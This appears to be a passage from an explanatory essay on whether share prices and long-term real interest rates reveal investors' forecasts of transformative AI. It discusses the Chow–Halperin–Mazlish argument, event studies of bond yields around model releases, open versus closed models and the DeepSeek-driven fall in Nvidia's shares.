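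Waiting is worth much less to someone buying listed shares than to the developer. The developer gains by waiting because finishing the data centre costs $90 billion whether the news is good or bad. A share price changes with the news, so an investor who waits a year before buying the company in the three-path example will pay more after a good year and less after a slow one, and on average will save nothing. Waiting helps only if the investor expects to understand the news better than other buyers do, or can't easily sell again after buying.

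Private investors can negotiate better terms. A right to buy 1% of that company in a year, at today's price plus 10%, would be worth about $0.7 billion on the figures above, because its holder could choose to use it only after a good year. Venture investors often get similar protections, such as being paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold. Kurz and colleagues cite research that found headline valuations from such deals were, on average, about 48% higher than the fair value of the ordinary shares. A private AI company's reported valuation may therefore include the price of protections that people who buy its ordinary shares after a listing don't get.

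## Whether market prices reveal a forecast of AI progress

An investor who can't judge chips and algorithms might look to market prices for a forecast of AI progress. These prices are public, and they are set by thousands of people who have weighed the evidence with money at stake. But it is hard to tell which of their beliefs a given price reflects.

### One share price, many beliefs

An outsider who sees only an AI developer's price can't tell whether buyers see a 50% chance of a plateau or none, because different forecasts can lead to the same price. The developer in the three-path example was worth $1.59 trillion to an investor who saw a 75% chance that progress would continue and, if it did, a 53% chance that the company would keep its lead. It would be worth the same to an investor who was certain of progress but saw only a 37% chance that the company would keep its lead, or to one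 who saw a 50% chance of progress and, if it continued, an 85% chance that the company would keep its lead.

The discount rate, which is the return investors require, is also unknown. Good news about AI can raise it along with expected profits, so a falling share price doesn't necessarily mean investors have become more pessimistic about progress.

Demand for the shares can also move the price. Anthropic's shares lost a fifth of their value between the opening on their first day and the close on their second. People's expectations of future models are unlikely to have changed that much in two days. If some people buy AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs to AI, as Chen suggests, they will pay more than their forecast of profits alone would justify.

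### The argument from interest rates

Government bonds avoid some of these problems, because the payments on them don't depend on which AI company wins. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that long-term real interest rates contain a forecast of advanced AI. A real rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Some governments sell bonds whose payments rise with inflation, and the yields on those bonds measure real rates fairly directly. The argument runs as follows:

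1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would either make the economy grow extremely fast or, if it went badly wrong, kill everyone.
2. People who expect to be much richer later, or dead, have less reason to save now.
3. When people save less and try to borrow more, real interest rates rise.
4. Long-term real rates are low.
5. Bond investors make good use of public information.

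If all five premises are true, transformative AI is probably not coming soon. Someone who still expects it soon has to reject the fifth, and should then be able to make money by betting that rates will rise.

The second and third premises come from a standard formula in economics:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth rate of consumption. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it. σ measures how much they dislike consuming far more in some years than in others. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The risk of extinction raises ρ. If a lender thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year, a $10 loan has to pay back $20 to be worth $10 on average, so the interest rate would be 100%.

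Nobody is certain of a boom, and a small chance of one affects interest rates surprisingly little. Suppose the economy grows 2% a year for five years and may then grow 30% a year for the next five. If the boom doesn't happen, growth stays at 2%. The same values of ρ and σ give these ten-year real rates:

| Chance of the boom | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 25% | 5.0% |
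| 50% | 7.6% |
| Certain | 16.3% |

A 10% chance of the boom raises expected output in year ten by 24% but raises the interest rate by less than a percentage point. Lenders would already be rich in a boom, so an extra dollar would be worth little to them, and they care less about that outcome than its probability suggests. Ordinary interest rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't consider a boom likely, but weak evidence that they have ruled one out.

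Chow and colleagues assume a 15% chance of extinction if transformative AI arrives. They calculate that a 20% chance of such AI by 2043 would add 1.1 percentage points to the thirty-year real interest rate, a 45% chance by 2043 would add about 3, and a 50% chance by 2027 would add 13. The American thirty-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and no real rate in their data had ever gone above 5%. They concluded that investors thought transformative AI within ten years was very unlikely.

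They later expanded the post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). It finds that higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, with a similar link in 89 countries when real rates are calculated using inflation forecasts. However, the data cover only about thirty years, many of the periods overlap, and none of these countries has grown at close to 30% a year.

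The evidence about extinction is less direct. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings suggest that people plan less for a future they don't expect to see. But neither shows how much interest rates would rise if everyone faced the same risk, because a person with a fatal illness lives in an economy where everyone else still wants to save.

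### Why rates have risen since 2022

Real rates are now much higher. Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) put the American thirty-year real yield at around 3% in August, near an 18-year high. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). If AI were the only reason for the rise since 2022, Chow and colleagues' model would imply that investors now see roughly a one-in-four chance of transformative AI within about twenty years.

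But there are other good explanations. The American government is borrowing about 6% of GDP this year, central banks have stopped buying bonds, and investors expect official interest rates to rise. By mid-August, AI companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had also issued almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026, twice as much as in the whole of 2025. In *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026) expect the financing needs of AI data centres to be large and persistent. Lenders may want a higher return to buy so many bonds, even if they have no opinion about transformative AI.

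Two market scares in autumn 2026 gave conflicting evidence on whether AI has been pushing up bond yields. On 15 October the ten-year yield fell 0.09 percentage points, even though two reports showed higher inflation than expected. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributed the fall to worries about AI. Three weeks later AI shares fell sharply, but Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found essentially no effect on long-term yields. Brooks argues that if AI had been pushing yields up, they should have fallen when investors began to worry about stricter rules for data centres, and therefore attributes the rise in yields to government debt. One week is weak evidence, but it counts against the view that AI explains most of the rise.

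Anyone who bet on higher real rates, as the post suggested, has made money. An inflation-linked bond whose price falls 20% for each percentage point rise in real yields would have lost about 28% of its value. This doesn't prove the bettor was right about AI, because a rise in real rates caused by government borrowing would have produced the same gain.

### Objections to reading yields as a forecast

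Even if bond investors form careful expectations, interest rates depend on consumption rather than on what models can do. Kapoor and colleagues expect capability to keep growing quickly while organisations change slowly, and someone who agreed with them would not expect 30% economic growth. Real interest rates could therefore be low even if models outperformed every human expert on METR's tasks.

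Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If growth only meant more of the same goods, people would soon have enough and an extra dollar would matter less to them. If it brought new goods that they badly wanted, such as treatments that added decades to their lives, they might save more to afford them. Interest rates could then stay low even if investors expected a boom.

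The effect on interest rates also depends on who gets richer. Chow and colleagues argue that wealthy people have the most influence on prices, so rates should rise even if only a minority gains. But the people who gain from AI may mostly own shares, while others hold the safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) gives the abstract of a model of this case by the economist Caleb Maresca. In the model, growth jumps from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return investors get for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. This shows that AI growth could lower safe interest rates instead of raising them, but it is not evidence that this has happened.

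Other critics doubt that bond traders think about transformative AI at all. One reader of the original post argued that prices can't reflect a forecast that hardly any traders have made. Another pointed out that Jane Street, a trading firm with many employees who follow the AI debate, doesn't make bets on interest rates that could take years to pay off. An investor might have to wait a decade for such a bet to succeed, and would die before collecting the money if AI proved as deadly as some people fear.

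Chow and colleagues answer that if interest rates were wrong by three percentage points, investors could make about $1 trillion in American government bonds alone, which should attract someone to trade on the error. They also give an example of investors working out a government secret. The government had not disclosed that its hydrogen bombs used lithium, but after the bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, while shares in producers of other suspected materials hardly moved.

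Readers offered Covid as a counterexample. Some were preparing for the virus by early February 2020, but American share prices began to crash only on 20 February. Another reader replied that the virus was clearly spreading in several countries outside China at almost exactly that time. Either way, the lithium and Covid cases involve weeks or months, so they are weak evidence of how well investors price events twenty years away.

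### How yields move when new models appear

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi try to isolate the effect of AI by looking at how yields changed around the release of new models. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Some outsiders see a model before its release and others take time to understand it, so the study follows yields from 30 trading days before each date to 30 after.

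Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so many of these periods overlap. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that estimates a typical change for each day before and after a release, and adds the effects together when a day falls near several releases. To check whether the result could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates, keeping the number of dates in each year the same.

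Long-term yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities (the time until a bond is repaid) and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. Most of the fall began two or three weeks before the release. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates produced a result this extreme about 4% of the time when the window covered 15 days on each side, and 13% of the time when it covered the full 30 days on each side.

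The study then separates good news about AI progress from bad, using forecasts from Metaculus, a site where users predict when the first general AI system will appear. The median predicted date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17, a result that random dates matched less than 1% of the time over the shorter window and 4% over the longer one. Around the other 13, yields neither fell clearly nor rose.

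The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), was much smaller, covering 17 dates in 2023 and 2024. It included the Chinese developer DeepSeek, took simple averages and did not separate good news from bad. It found a fall of more than 0.12 percentage points and suggested that new models might have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effect on growth. When a revised abstract appeared that September, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question "No". The 2026 version still allows that investors became more pessimistic, but gives much more space to explanations in which they expect faster growth.

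In the 2025 version, yields tended to fall around releases but didn't move further than usual in either direction. This is puzzling because, if releases brought an unusual amount of news, they should have produced unusually large moves, some up and some down. Andrews and Farboodi wrote that they had expected large moves and found the opposite. The later split by type of news makes chance a less likely explanation, but 17 releases in three eventful years is still a small sample.

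### Why good news might lower yields

By the formula above, news that brings a boom or a catastrophe closer should raise yields, so a fall around good news needs explaining. Investors may expect AI to slow consumption growth. But to explain the whole fall, each release would have to lower expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or 1.47 points across all 30 releases. That is most of a rich country's normal annual growth, and it is hard to believe investors became that pessimistic.

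Investors might instead have become less worried about extinction, or less hopeful of limitless abundance. Either outcome would make savings pointless, so both have the same effect on bond prices. Each release would have to lower investors' estimate of the yearly chance of such an outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or 2.9 points in total. Unless their estimate rose again between releases, it would have had to start at about 3% a year, which is 26% over ten years. Few investors can have believed that when ChatGPT had just appeared. Andrews and Farboodi also find that ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones, which a change in the chance of these outcomes can't explain by itself.

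Greater uncertainty could also lower yields, because people who are unsure about the future save more. Andrews and Farboodi find that this effect plays little part in a simplified model. But the model relies on strong assumptions, including that a single typical investor can stand in for everyone. If the gains from AI go mainly to the wealthy, who save more of their income, the extra savings could lower interest rates even as most people become better off.

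In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron offer the most optimistic explanation. When the economy grows faster, the American government collects more tax but doesn't spend much more. Official rules of thumb suggest that if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion of revenue and saves only $43 billion of mandatory spending. Faster growth has the opposite effect, which makes government debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the value of that debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points.

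On those figures, the 0.09-point fall they report around AI releases would require only 0.013 points of extra growth per release, which seems much more plausible than the gloomy explanation. But in their calculation, the government runs a deficit, on balance, over the next thirty years, so all of the debt's present value depends on surpluses after 2055. They also admit that Congress might give away the extra revenue in tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003. If new models made American debt safer, the price of insurance against an American default should fall, but Andrews and Farboodi find no strong pattern in that price around the releases.

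None of these explanations accounts for why yields fell on good news but did not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases weren't really bad. Metaculus users still raised their estimate of the chance of human-level AI before 2040 by an average of half a percentage point around the 13 releases that pushed back the predicted date for general AI, compared with 1.3 points around the 17 good ones.

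### Open models and the DeepSeek shock

Nearly all the releases in these studies were closed models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeats the exercise with 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. Over the 15 trading days on each side of a release, long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed model and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

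If yields responded only to better technology, they should have moved the same way around open and closed models. Open models tend to be further behind the frontier, and many come from China, but neither fact explains the difference. In Björkegren's data, it also doesn't matter whether Metaculus users moved their date for general AI earlier or later, which fits poorly with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. Investors may think that closed models enrich a few companies while open ones spread the gains, or that open models lead more firms to borrow and build their own systems. The dates may also have coincided with unrelated news. The rise around open models is the less certain part of the finding, because some tests can't distinguish it from the general upward trend in yields.

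An open model also caused a sharp fall in Nvidia's shares. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests and cost far less to use. DeepSeek had also reported spending under $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which took nearly $600 billion off its market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Shares in Apple and Meta, which stood to gain from cheaper models, rose.

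Nvidia's share price fell sharply on 27 January after people learned that good models could be cheaper than they had thought. Reading the price as a forecast of AI progress would have wrongly suggested a severe setback. Demand for chips is the number of tasks people give to AI multiplied by the compute each task needs. If a new method cuts the compute per task to a tenth and people then run five times as many tasks, demand for chips halves. If they run twenty times as many, it doubles. In January investors feared the first case. Later events looked more like the second, and in the first half of 2026 the price of renting Nvidia's older H100 chips was rising.

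Even a 17% fall doesn't show what investors had come to believe. They might have seen a new 34% chance that the shares would be worth half as much, or they might all have lowered their profit forecasts by 17%. The timing also suggests that prices don't absorb AI news at once, because R1 had already been public for a week and its underlying model for a month.

Smaller reactions are almost impossible to detect in share prices. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response to the new models in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500 index of large American companies. If Nvidia's shares typically move 3% in a day, they move about 23% over 60 trading days. Averaging 30 such periods still leaves random variation of about 4%, enough to hide a modest effect. The lack of a clear response is therefore no evidence that investors ignored the models.

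### How far to defer

Bond yields bear most directly on whether the whole economy is about to grow at unheard-of speed, and forecasters should give them some weight on that question. How much depends on how likely investors would be to notice such a boom coming. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds of a boom within ten years, then learns that yields look ordinary. If investors had an 80% chance of noticing a coming boom, the forecaster's estimate should fall to 17%. With a 50% chance it should fall to 33%, and with a 20% chance to 44%. The criticisms above make the 80% figure hard to defend, but 20% seems too low with so much money at stake.

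Bond yields are much weaker evidence about whether time horizons will keep doubling or whether a model will soon match the best AI researchers. METR and Epoch test such abilities directly, and bond investors have no obvious advantage in interpreting the results. A fall in yields of a tenth of a percentage point after a model release is also of little use to a forecaster, because economists disagree about whether it reflects optimism or pessimism.

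Yields are most useful to someone valuing an AI company as part of the discount rate. If the return investors want fell from 10% to 9.9%, the value of a company that matures in ten years would rise by about 2.4%, whatever the reason for the fall. An investor can use today's yields this way without deciding what they imply about AI.

Share prices are a poor guide to what other people think about AI capability, but it is still hard to value a company more accurately than the market does. An investor who expects faster progress than most people do has no reason to buy a developer's shares if other buyers already expect the same progress, or if rivals will earn the profits. To justify paying more than other buyers would, the investor needs to know which part of those buyers' valuation is wrong, and public benchmark results are unlikely to be enough.
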